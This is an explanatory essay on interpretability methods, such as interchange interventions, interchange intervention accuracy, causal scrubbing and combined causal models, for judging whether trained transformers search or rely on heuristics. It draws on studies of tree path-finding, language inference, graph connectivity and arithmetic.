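# How to describe neural networks that mix search with learned heuristics

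## Search, heuristics and the test that tells them apart

A search algorithm finds an answer by working through possible steps or states. For example, breadth-first search explores a maze outwards from the entrance one step at a time, and backward chaining starts at the goal and works back towards the present position. A heuristic is a rule that guesses an answer from features of the present input without working through the steps that lead to it. A chess player is using a heuristic if she puts a knight near the centre because knights usually do well there. She is searching if she tries out replies in her head before she moves. This kind of search, which works out future steps internally before choosing the present one, is called look-ahead.

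Neural networks can use both search and heuristics. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the procedure, so when a trained network solves a maze or a chess position, the correct answer doesn't show how the network found it. Researchers who have looked inside such networks have found some that run a recognisable search on short or easy problems but rely heavily on cruder rules for the rest. A hybrid network is a trained network in which a search-like computation and heuristics both contribute to the answers. There is no settled way to describe one, and the description affects what people expect of the network. Someone who thinks a network searches will expect it to cope with new problems of the same kind, whereas a heuristic can fail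 as soon as the problems stop resembling the training examples.

### A tree with five nodes

In a small tree, node 1 is the root, nodes 2 and 3 hang under node 1, node 4 hangs under node 2, and node 5 hangs under node 3. A network receives the list of connections, a goal and the starting point, which is always the root, and must name the first step towards the goal. The right answer is 2 for goal 4 and 3 for goal 5. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a small network the same kind of task with 16-node trees in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*.

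Backward chaining starts at the goal and moves from each node to its parent until it reaches a child of the root. If the goal is 4, the procedure finds the connection that ends in 4, which comes from 2. Node 2 is a child of the root, so the procedure stops and returns 2.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that their network uses a heuristic like "prefer a child that is not a leaf", where a leaf is a node with nothing under it. This rule does not depend on the goal. In the five-node tree, it cannot choose between 2 and 3, because each has a node under it. Without node 5, node 3 is a leaf, so the rule picks 2, which is correct for goal 4. Backward chaining also gives 2, so nobody could tell from the answer which procedure had produced it.

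An experimenter can look for trees on which the two procedures disagree, but this rules out only the heuristics the experimenter has thought of, and the network may have learned a better one. To tell whether the network finds the goal's parent as a step towards its answer, the experimenter has to look for a representation of that parent inside the network.

### Swapping an intermediate result

To compare a network with an algorithm, one needs to write both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that compute each from others. Backward chaining on the five-node tree needs four variables: the tree, the goal, the goal's parent and the answer. One rule computes the parent from the tree and the goal, and another copies the parent into the answer. A network is also a causal model, with one variable for the activity of each unit and rules that come from the weights. *Causal Abstraction*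 (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that networks are much easier to study this way than brains or economies, because an experimenter can read and set every variable exactly.

An alignment is a proposed pairing of each variable in the algorithm with its own group of units in the network, along with a map from that group's activity to the variable's values. Units outside these groups are not part of the alignment. Suppose an alignment pairs the goal's parent with H, a group of units halfway through the network.

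An interchange intervention tests such a proposal by running the network on one input, the base, while setting part of its activity to the value it takes on another input, the source. Suppose the base is the five-node tree with goal 4 and the source is the same tree with goal 5. In the algorithm, the parent is 2 on the base and 3 on the source, so replacing the 2 with 3 in the base run changes the answer from 2 to 3. We can work this out without running the network. The experimenter then runs the network on the source, records the activity of H, and overwrites H with that recording during a run on the base. If the network now answers 3, the alignment has passed one trial. If the network were only checking for leaves, its answer would not depend on the goal, so the swap should not change it.

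One successful swap doesn't prove that H holds the parent. If H held a copy of the goal and a later layer looked up the parent, moving a 5 into H would also change the answer from 2 to 3. To separate the two possibilities, the source needs a different tree, such as one where 4 hangs under 3 and 5 hangs under 2. The source's goal is again 4, so its parent is now 3. The swap then changes the base answer to 3 if H holds the parent, but leaves it at 2 if H holds the goal, since it replaces a 4 with a 4.

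Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, studied a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found activity that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split that activity almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. At that point the model had stored which words they were, and it computed the relation between them later.

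An easier method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the goal's parent from the activity of H. But a probe only shows a correlation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A swap that changes the answer in the predicted way shows that the later layers use the information in H.

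### The score

When an algorithm and a network, under a given alignment, respond alike to matching interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Trained networks seldom pass every trial, so in practice experimenters report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a single swapped variable and a set of inputs *I*,

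$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b \in I}\;\sum_{s \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{H \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{P \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here *N* with its subscript is the network's answer on base *b* when H is set to its activity on source *s*, and *A* with its subscript is the algorithm's answer on *b* when the parent variable P is set to its value on *s*. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

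The five-node tree with goals 4 and 5 gives two inputs, and therefore four pairs of base and source. A network that computes the goal's parent in H and uses it agrees on all four pairs, so its IIA is 100%. A network that always answers 2 agrees whenever the source has goal 4, so it scores 50%. A network that solves the task perfectly but makes no use of H also scores 50%, because the intervention never changes its answers and it agrees only when base and source are the same input. A network can therefore score 50% without using H, and what a higher score would justify is a separate, hard question.

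That third network also shows why IIA differs from ordinary accuracy. The two coincide only if every base is its own source. In an introduction to the method, the Stanford AI Lab stresses that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task but imperfect IIA, because it has found a good solution that differs from the algorithm's. IIA is the usual measure of faithfulness, which is how well a proposed description matches what the network computes. Under the general definition in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues, the experimenter can also weight the swaps by any probability distribution, so a score depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the network.

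### Finding a direction to swap

So far H has been a group of units that somebody picked. Picking is difficult, and the right thing to swap may not be a group of units at all. *Finding Alignments* (Geiger and colleagues) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" when their activities add up to more than 1.8. On input (0, 1) the activities are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is "false". On (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is "true". If the first unit holds the first input, then replacing its activity on (0, 1), the base, with its activity on (1, 1), the source, should make both inputs count as 1, and the algorithm predicts "true". But the activities now add up to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and fails the swap, even though it handles every ordinary input correctly.

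The fault is in the alignment. On a graph with one axis for each unit's activity, the network stores the first input along a line 20 degrees from the first unit's axis, so each unit carries some information about both inputs. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives each input its own axis. After the position along the rotated axis is swapped and everything is rotated back, the network outputs "true", as predicted.

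Distributed alignment search looks for the right rotation in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where nobody can find it by eye. It starts with some rotation of the activity, performs many swaps along the rotated axes, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions. Then it adjusts the rotation slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, but here it changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights and the algorithm fixed. The experimenter still has to choose which layer to search and how many of the rotated dimensions to swap.

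The gain from a learned rotation can be large. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify two pairs of objects as true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. Swapping groups of neighbouring neurons gave an IIA of at most 60% for that algorithm, in an exhaustive search of such groups. A learned rotation raised this to 100%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same data that trained the rotation, but the difference is far too large for these choices to explain.

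A tool that searches this freely might find things that are not there, so the same researchers ran it on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, the IIA stayed at chance. It rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a very wide random layer contains so many directions that some happen to push the output the right way.

### Patching and scrubbing

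Many researchers call the interchange intervention "activation patching". They run a network on one input, replace part of its activity with the corresponding activity from a run on another input, and measure how the output changes. They often have no particular algorithm in mind, and measure the size of the effect to find out whether a component matters. Brinkmann and colleagues, for instance, measure the gap between the network's raw scores for the two inputs' correct answers.

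Causal scrubbing instead exchanges activations that should be equivalent under a hypothesis and measures how much of the network's performance survives. Suppose the hypothesis is again that H holds the goal's parent. The base has goal 4, whose parent is 2, so its H activation can be exchanged with one from another tree where the goal is a different node but its parent is also 2. If the hypothesis is right, H holds the same thing in both cases, and the exchange should not hurt performance. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies this recursively, from the output back to the inputs, and also replaces whatever is irrelevant under the hypothesis with activations from random inputs. Setting the irrelevant parts to zero would be simpler, but it can put the network into a state that no real input produces, in which case a drop in performance is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

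The result is a fraction of recovered loss, where loss is the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers that training tries to reduce. In the version that Brinkmann and colleagues use,

$$\text{recovered loss} = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{scrubbed}} - \text{loss}_{\text{random}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{model}} - \text{loss}_{\text{random}}}$$

The random loss is the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to every answer. If the random loss is 2.0, the intact network's loss is 0.1 and the scrubbed network's loss is 0.29, the hypothesis recovers 90% of the difference between the random and intact losses. Unlike IIA, this score does not require the network to produce a specific new answer after an exchange. Because the score compares average losses, an exchange that raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others can appear harmless.

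### Why one network ends up with both

The networks in most of these experiments are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Each layer handles all positions of the input at once, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the problem. A network that climbs a tree one level per layer, like the one Brinkmann and colleagues studied, will run out of layers before it reaches the top of a deep enough tree.

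The limit is less strict than it sounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) considers tasks in which a machine with finitely many states reads a sequence of symbols and changes state at each one. A network that uses one layer per symbol needs 100 layers to follow such a machine through 100 symbols. But suppose the machine is a lamp and each symbol either presses its switch or does nothing. A single layer can then work out the lamp's final state by counting the presses and checking whether the total is odd. The paper proves that for any machine with finitely many states, a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length is enough, because the network can combine neighbouring steps into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. The paper calls these solutions "shortcuts", but they are exact, not heuristics.

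Training can blur the difference, however. Transformers that handled the lamp task almost perfectly on sequences like those in training lost accuracy as the proportion of presses moved away from one half. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the network counts the presses and then converts the count into odd or even, and very high or very low counts were rare in training. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state, stayed perfectly accurate. Limited depth therefore pushes a network away from the step-by-step procedure and towards parallel methods, and a partly learned parallel method works like a guess on inputs that were rare in training.

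This explains why a network might not learn the obvious algorithm, but not why a network that has learned a sound algorithm would keep a crude guess alongside it. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain this most directly in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. Their task is to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. They prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this on every graph in which no two connected nodes are more than 3<sup>*L*</sup> steps apart, since each layer can triple the distance covered so far. For any choice of non-negative weights, the network fails on some graph in which two connected nodes are 3<sup>*L*</sup> + 1 steps apart.

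Training still includes pairs of nodes beyond that reach, and errors on them still add to the loss. The algorithm cannot handle these pairs, but a heuristic that predicts a path whenever both nodes have many connections is often right on random graphs. Distant pairs therefore strengthen the heuristic, while graphs that fall into separate pieces weaken it because it produces false positives on them. Which of the two the network learns depends on the mix of training graphs. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes, and it was almost perfect on new graphs of the same sort. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, it got almost none entirely right, although no distance in them exceeds nine steps, which is within the reach of two layers. The same kind of network did handle the chains when it was trained only on graphs within its reach.

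The proofs cover the simplified transformer and assume that its weights treat all nodes alike, which is approximately true of trained versions. The weights of each layer are then a sum of two parts, one that extends paths and one that counts connections. Both parts can be active on the same input, and nothing in the sum switches from one to the other when a problem gets too long.

An interchange test on such a network may well succeed on some inputs and fail on others, and the average won't show which inputs those are. Suppose half the test trees are shallow and half are deep, and every swap is between two trees in the same group. One network matches backward chaining on all the shallow swaps and half the deep ones. Another matches it on three quarters of the swaps in each group. Both have an IIA of 75%, but the first follows the algorithm reliably on shallow trees, while the second doesn't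 follow it reliably in either group.

One could call backward chaining a partial abstraction of the network that is perfect on shallow trees, meaning a causal abstraction that holds only on some inputs, or only approximately. This makes the description weaker, where strength is the share of inputs for which it makes a claim about intermediate steps, because it no longer covers deep trees. One could instead add a second procedure for the deep trees and write a combined model, a causal model that assigns different inputs to different algorithms. Or one could take the failures on deep trees as a sign that the network never searched, and that its heuristics merely agree with backward chaining when the tree is small. How should one choose between these descriptions if the same network passes the test on one tree and fails it on the next?

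## The view that the network is a searcher on part of its inputs

One option is to keep calling the network a searcher but state the inputs on which it searches. Physicists often limit their descriptions this way. The school formula for the period of a pendulum ignores how far the pendulum swings, but it is accurate to within 1% for swings of up to 20 degrees from the vertical and gets steadily less accurate beyond that. Physicists still accept the formula within its limits, and they treat the pendulum as one system for both small and large swings. Likewise, the claim "this network runs backward chaining when the goal is at most five steps away" could be true whatever the network does with more distant goals.

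A description of a network as a searcher on part of its inputs needs a boundary that can be checked in advance and explained by theory, as the pendulum formula has. The formula is useful because anyone can measure the angle before timing the swing, and so can tell whether to trust the result. It is accurate only for small angles because it replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, and the two are nearly equal only when the angle is small.

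### Perfect sets in language inference

Researchers described a network this way in some of the earliest interchange experiments. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied the language model BERT on 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in a single word. The task is to judge whether the first sentence entails the second. "The children are holding flowers" entails "the children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. If both sentences contain "not", the entailment runs the other way. A simple algorithm solves the task with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words: it works out which word is more general, then reverses the result if the sentences contain "not".

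Before any training on these pairs, BERT was right on 94.4% of those without "not" and 2.2% of those with it, as if the "not" were missing. After training on some of the negated pairs, it got 90% of the remaining negated pairs right, even though they used different words. Geiger and colleagues then looked for a place where the trained model stores the relation between the words. They tried a sample of swaps at each of 36 places, chose the place where successful swaps clustered most, and ran all of the roughly 7 million possible swaps there. They then looked for sets of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer that the algorithm predicts, rather than averaging the outcomes. The largest set they found had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37.

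A single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same set. This strict rule follows from the claim that the chosen activity holds the relation between the words and nothing else that later layers use. If that is true, every swap must work, so one failure shows that something else matters. The size of the largest perfect set can therefore differ greatly from what IIA suggests. Suppose 1,000 examples form 500 pairs, and swaps fail only between the two members of a pair. Then 1,000 of the million swaps fail and IIA is 99.9%, but the largest perfect set has only 500 examples, because it can include only one member of each pair. If instead one example failed as a base with all 999 other sources, IIA would be almost the same, but dropping that example would leave a perfect set of 999.

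A large set can also be meaningless. A network could answer every example correctly without using the chosen place, so that no swap there changes its answer. The algorithm also predicts no change when the two examples have the same relation, so every such swap passes. Each relation occurs in half of the examples, so this network would have a perfect set of 1,339 examples. To exclude such cases, Geiger and colleagues counted only sets that contain both relations, in which some swaps must change the answer.

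They also compared their sets with chance. If each pair of examples passed or failed on a coin flip, the expected number of perfect sets of size *k* among *n* examples would be

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}$$

With 2,678 examples, this is below 10<sup>−8</sup> for any *k* above 20, so coin flips would almost never produce a set of 98. But coin flips are a weak baseline, because sentences about similar things produce similar activity in a network. Successes and failures therefore cluster, which makes large sets much more likely.

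A comparison between two trained networks is more convincing. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues used a harder task, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and an algorithm with 14 intermediate variables. They tested each variable separately, on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. BERT, which had 88.5% accuracy, had sizeable perfect sets for almost every variable, while an older type of network with 46.3% accuracy had much smaller ones. So not every trained network has large perfect sets. They say that their account of what BERT computes is valid only on the sets where the match holds.

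### Climbing a tree one edge per layer

The best case for this view is the 2024 work by Brinkmann and colleagues, because its domain is bounded by a number that anyone can check. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 150,000 random 16-node binary trees. The input lists the tree's connections, or edges, in random order, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The network must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It got the entire path right on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. By the researchers' formula there are about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible trees, so the network cannot have memorised the answers.

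Each layer has one attention head, a component that copies information from some positions in the input to others. The first layer's head gathers each edge in the list into one position. For an edge from 7 to 12, it copies the 7 to the position of the 12. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by using a probe to recover the edge from that position. The probe's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every true case and raises no false alarms, rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. The same layer copies the goal to the last position of the input, where the network makes its prediction.

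The later heads then climb the tree. Suppose the path from the root runs through 7 and 12 to the goal, 4. The second layer's head finds the edge that ends in 4 and copies its starting node, 12, to the last position. The third layer's head finds the edge that ends in 12 and copies 7, a child of the root and therefore the right next step. Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads". The first layer is needed for the edge list, so the other five can climb at most five edges. If the root is only four edges above the goal, the sixth layer's head does not climb.

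The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the head in layer 4 writes the node three edges above the goal. If so, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, even if the trees differ elsewhere. When they swapped the heads' outputs in this way, they recovered close to 100% of the performance on paths of up to five edges.

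This result alone would also fit a head that does nothing, because exchanging its output would be harmless too. But information about the edges can reach the last position only through the heads, and there is only one per layer, so they cannot all do nothing. The result also counts against a heuristic based on leaves, at least on short paths. An exchanged output comes from another tree, so any information it carried about leaves would often be wrong for the current tree, yet performance hardly dropped.

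However, Brinkmann and colleagues do not report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). An interchange intervention using a source tree that has a different node in that place would be a stricter test, because the network would have to give a new answer.

### When the goal is too far away

On paths of more than five edges, the description still fits the heads in the first four layers but not those in the last two. When Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the outputs of the later heads under the same hypothesis, the network gave wrong answers with high confidence. They conclude that these two heads cannot be described as deduction heads for all inputs. They also found two other mechanisms that help with distant goals.

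One is more backward chaining, at other positions in the input. Some positions contain nothing the network still needs, because they hold a comma or a node whose information an earlier layer has already copied elsewhere. At these positions, which the paper calls register tokens, the network climbs the tree from other nodes in parallel with the main climb. The edge list comes before the goal, and each position in this kind of transformer can use information only from earlier positions, so the starting nodes cannot depend on the goal. They depend mostly on the position. For instance, position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list.

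The last layers can then join these partial paths to the main one. If the main climb has reached node 9 and a register token holds a path from 9 up to node 3, copying that path to the last position takes the climb several edges further at once. A probe recovered the partial paths after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93, although the researchers had inferred what each path should be from the network's own attention patterns. They got better evidence by replacing the activity at register tokens, after the fourth layer, with activity from another tree. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five, but it had a significant effect on longer paths.

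The other mechanism is the preference for children that are not leaves. The last two heads attend to the end node of every edge except those that leave the current position. Each of these edges lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts. If every change were one point, a leaf elsewhere in the tree would lose one point, while a node elsewhere with one child would lose one and gain one. The edge into a child of the current position is excluded, so the child's score stays at zero if it is a leaf and rises if it has children.

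Probes detect this information late in the network. The F1 score for the children of the current position is 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6. The score for whether those children are leaves is 0.50 after layer 5 and 0.96 after layer 6. The paper does not split these scores by path length, so we can't tell from them whether the network checks for leaves only on long paths.

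This crude check works well because the trees are small. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, leaving only two off the path. If these two hang from different nodes of the path, both are leaves, and the check picks the right child at each fork. The exception is a fork directly above the goal, where both children are leaves, but there the goal is close enough for the search to find. If instead one of the two is the child of the other, like nodes 3 and 5 in the five-node tree, the check cannot choose between the branches. We can therefore infer little from an accuracy of 99.7% about how much the network searches on long paths.

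Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the scrubbing test without scrubbing what the attention heads in the last two layers take from register tokens and from the end nodes of edges. This time they recovered most of the performance across the whole range of path lengths. The result locates the extra help that the network gets on long paths, but doesn't show that the help is search, because the test exempted that part of the computation.

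### Drawing the boundary before or after the test

The most serious objection to this view is that it can be made to fit almost anything. An experimenter could run every swap, keep the inputs on which the swaps succeed, and call them the domain. A failed swap would then shrink the domain instead of refuting the description.

The perfect sets in language inference are open to this objection, because nobody can tell whether a new sentence pair belongs with the 98 without running the swaps. Vocabulary may mark a boundary, since these examples contain only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data (such as "flowers" as against "plants"). Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that the set covers a coherent region of meaning, but they noticed it after finding the set. One could turn it into a prediction by writing new sentences with the same 13 words and checking whether swaps between them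 succeed.

The same algorithm, with the same alignment, matches BERT perfectly within each of the four sets, but presumably not across them, or the procedure would have found one larger set. This is also odd, because if the pendulum formula holds for swings of up to 5 degrees and for swings between 5 and 20, it holds for all swings of up to 20. BERT may store the relation differently for different families of words. Or the activity may hold the words themselves, as the later experiments with learned rotations suggest. Together the four sets contain 245 examples, about 9% of the data. The true domain could be larger, since Geiger and colleagues searched only one place exhaustively and had no practical way to find the largest set. But a larger set found in the same way would have the same problem.

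Path length is a much better boundary, because one can count the edges between the current position and the goal before running the network, and the limit of five has an explanation. The number of layers alone doesn't explain it, since six layers could reach 729 steps under the tripling rule of Ye and colleagues. One also has to know that each head climbs a single edge, which Brinkmann and colleagues learned by looking inside the network.

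Once the mechanism is known, though, it leads to predictions that could turn out false. If a network with eight layers learned the same method, it should climb seven edges, but Brinkmann and colleagues studied only one depth. Ye and colleagues tested their own rule on simplified transformers with two and three layers. These were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and became unreliable beyond that. The test checked only answers, not intermediate steps, but both limits follow from the theory independently of the results.

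A network's depth limits how far an algorithm can reach, but the network may not use the algorithm everywhere within that limit. The ordinary two-layer transformer failed on Ye and colleagues' ten-node chains even though it never had to cover a distance beyond its reach. The claim that Brinkmann and colleagues' network searches on short paths therefore rests on the scrubbing results. The network was trained on shuffled edge lists, but the analysis covers only lists that begin with the leaves and work up to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register tokens. So far, there is good evidence of search only when the goal is within five edges and the leaves are listed first.

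That domain consists of individual predictions, and a single tree can involve predictions both inside and outside it. On a path of nine edges, the network makes nine predictions, and the goal is more than five edges away only for the first four. So the network may start a path with help from the leaf check and finish it by searching. How well the description fits depends on whether one counts whole paths or single predictions.

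Later theory suggests that the limit comes from having to answer in one pass. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, studied the same task but let the network write down intermediate steps. Their single-layer transformer writes the path from the goal up to the root, one edge at a time, and then writes it again in reverse. One head follows the path while another signals when to switch direction. A longer path takes more written steps but needs no more layers.

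Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution. With enough training, the error becomes arbitrarily small on any given tree that uses node labels from the training vocabulary, even if the tree's shape or path length never occurred in training. In their experiments, training on regular binary trees also brought the error close to zero on 1,024 irregular test trees. The proof assumes a favourable starting point. The researchers fix many of the weights in advance, represent the nodes by mutually perpendicular vectors, and supply the correct intermediate steps during training. The proof also does not establish what the six-layer network computes. But it does show that backward chaining in transformers need not have a limit at a certain path length, and that such a limit can disappear when the network is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

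### Restricting inputs and restricting interventions

The term "input-restricted" abstraction sounds like the view in this section but means something else. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an abstraction that limits which *interventions* are allowed. An experimenter could set a group of units H to any combination of numbers, including combinations that no tree produces. An input-restricted intervention sets H only to values that the network can produce on some input, or on some input after other input-restricted interventions. Interchange interventions obey this rule because they copy activity from a real run.

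Work on causal abstraction has long used restrictions of this kind. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), by Beckers and Halpern, defines a strong form of abstraction that must allow every intervention on the simpler model. It also gives an example of two models that fail this standard, but where disallowing certain interventions on the more detailed model still makes a useful abstraction possible.

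Neither restriction implies the other. An input-restricted abstraction between backward chaining and a network must still hold for every tree, however deep. A failed swap between two deep trees would refute it, but wouldn't refute the claim that the network searches on shallow trees. If the base is a shallow tree and the source is a deep one, the swap is input-restricted, because H takes a value from a real run. But a description that covers only shallow trees doesn't predict the swap's result, since the source is outside its domain. Anyone who reports that an abstraction holds "on short paths" should therefore say whether this applies to the base, the source or both.

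Even with a clear boundary, the description doesn't cover inputs outside it. For Brinkmann and colleagues' network, these include the first steps of every long path, where the network relies heavily on the partial paths and the leaf check. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes covering more inputs by using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs.

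## The view that the network is a mixture of algorithms

When 70% of the swaps in an interchange test succeed, the algorithm may be a mostly correct description of the network or a misleading one that often happens to predict the right answer. Pîslar and colleagues start from this question and consider the perfect sets of Geiger and colleagues too rigid an answer. Their method lets the experimenter choose how many failures to tolerate, and it assigns the inputs that one algorithm cannot account for to another.

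### Combining causal models

A combined model consists of several causal models that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. It divides all possible inputs into groups, one for each model. On any input, only the model for that input's group is active, and the intermediate variables of the other models take a null value.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with the task of adding three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. If X is at most 3, their example adds X and Y first and then adds Z. If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y and Z first and then adds X. If X is larger than 6, it computes the total in one step. On 2 + 5 + 4, the variable for X + Y holds 7, the variable for Y + Z is empty, and the answer is 7 + 4 = 11. On 5 + 6 + 7, the variable for Y + Z holds 13, the variable for X + Y is empty, and the answer is 5 + 13 = 18. The researchers invented this split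 to show how the definition works and did not find it in a network.

The one-step model has a special role. Its only intermediate variable is the total, which it copies into the answer, so it makes no claim about how the network reaches the total. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that do not belong to the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs in the trivial model's group}}{\text{number of possible inputs}}$$

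In the example, four of the ten values of X are larger than 6, so the strength is 60%.

An experimenter can always increase a combined model's faithfulness by reducing its strength. A combined model that assigns every input to the trivial model is perfectly faithful and has a strength of zero. If every input goes to the model that adds X and Y first, the strength is 100%, but perhaps only 70% of the swaps succeed. The experimenter therefore sets a minimum IIA and looks for the strongest combined model that reaches it.

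### Assigning inputs to models

The experimenter first uses distributed alignment search to find an alignment for each candidate model separately. The next step is to run every possible swap for each candidate and record the results in what Pîslar and colleagues call an evaluation graph. Each input is a point in the graph. The connection between two inputs has weight 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions and 0.5 if it succeeds in only one, and there is no connection if both directions fail. The IIA of a group of inputs *S* is the average weight over all pairs in the group:

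$$\mathrm{IIA}(S) = \frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)}\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}$$

The procedure then assigns the inputs as follows:

1. For each candidate model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well connected they are in its graph, starting with the best connected.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays at or above the chosen minimum.
3. Compare the candidates' groups, and give the largest group to its model.
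4. Remove those inputs from all the graphs and start again with the rest. When no candidate can reach the minimum on what remains, leave the remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The paper's appendix gives an example with eight inputs, two candidate models and a minimum IIA of 40%. Eight inputs form 28 pairs. The weights in the better of the two graphs add up to 8, so the IIA over all the inputs is 8/28, or 29%, which is too low. The procedure adds the best-connected inputs first and finds a group of five with an IIA of 45%. The other three inputs have no connections to each other in the second graph, so they go to the trivial model. The combined model has a strength of 5/8, or 62%.

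This procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back. An input can rank high because of connections to inputs that end up outside the group, so the procedure may miss a stronger combined model.

The graph does answer the question about the 70%. The two networks described earlier both had an IIA of 75% for backward chaining. With a minimum IIA of 100%, backward chaining would be assigned all the shallow trees in the network that failed only on deep trees, but much smaller groups in the other network if its failures were scattered.

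### Adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it further until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They considered six candidate models besides the trivial one. Three have a variable for a single number (X, Y or Z), and three have a variable for the sum of two numbers. At each layer, they searched for the 256 dimensions, out of several thousand, that best matched each variable.

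Up to layer 4, the network kept the three numbers separate, and swaps of X, Y or Z alone worked well. At layer 11, only swaps of the total worked. The change between these layers was gradual, and no candidate except the trivial model fitted fully there. The models for X + Y and for Z alone did best. The researchers think X + Y has an advantage because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes Y it can already use X but not yet Z.

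They then assigned the inputs at layer 7, with minimum IIAs of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%. At 90% and above, combinations of models covered more inputs than their members did alone. For example, the models for Z and for Y + Z covered more inputs together than either did separately, and the combination of all the candidates covered the most. At 80%, combinations no longer had this advantage.

This result is doubtful evidence of a mixture of algorithms in the ordinary sense. The models for X and for X + Y describe stages of a computation, not rival ways to add three numbers. A network that adds X and Y first will hold X separately at an early layer and X + Y at a later one. Pîslar and colleagues describe their candidates as different points in a computation. So the combined model at layer 7 could be accurate for a network that uses one method throughout but finishes the first addition a layer or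 two sooner on some inputs. One could test this by repeating the assignment at layers 8 and 9 and checking whether the inputs in the group for X move to the group for X + Y.

### Boolean logic

The second task was to work out whether expressions such as "not (X and not Y)" are true. X and Y can each be true or false, the word between them is "and" or "or", and a "not" may stand before X, before Y and before the brackets. These six binary choices give 64 inputs. One method is to work out the brackets first and then apply the outer "not". Another is to move the outer "not" inside the brackets using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "(not A) or (not B)". GPT-2 small again learned the task perfectly, and the researchers analysed layer 10.

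When the minimum IIA was 100%, each candidate alone covered at most half of the 64 inputs. The model for X and the model for X after the "not" in front of it together covered 75%. The best reported pair covered 88%. One of its variables records whether there is a "not" in front of X, and the other holds the value of X after both that "not" and the outer one. That value is an intermediate result only in De Morgan's method. When the minimum was 80%, every candidate alone covered all 64 inputs.

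Some of these figures are less impressive than they look, because a variable that the network ignores would also score well on this task. "X and Y" is false whenever Y is false, which is the case for half of the 64 inputs. A swap on the X side should therefore change the answer only if the new value of X is different and Y is true. Each condition holds half the time, so only a quarter of swaps should change the answer. If the network ignored the swapped activity completely, the IIA would still be about 75%, so a minimum of 80% is a weak requirement.

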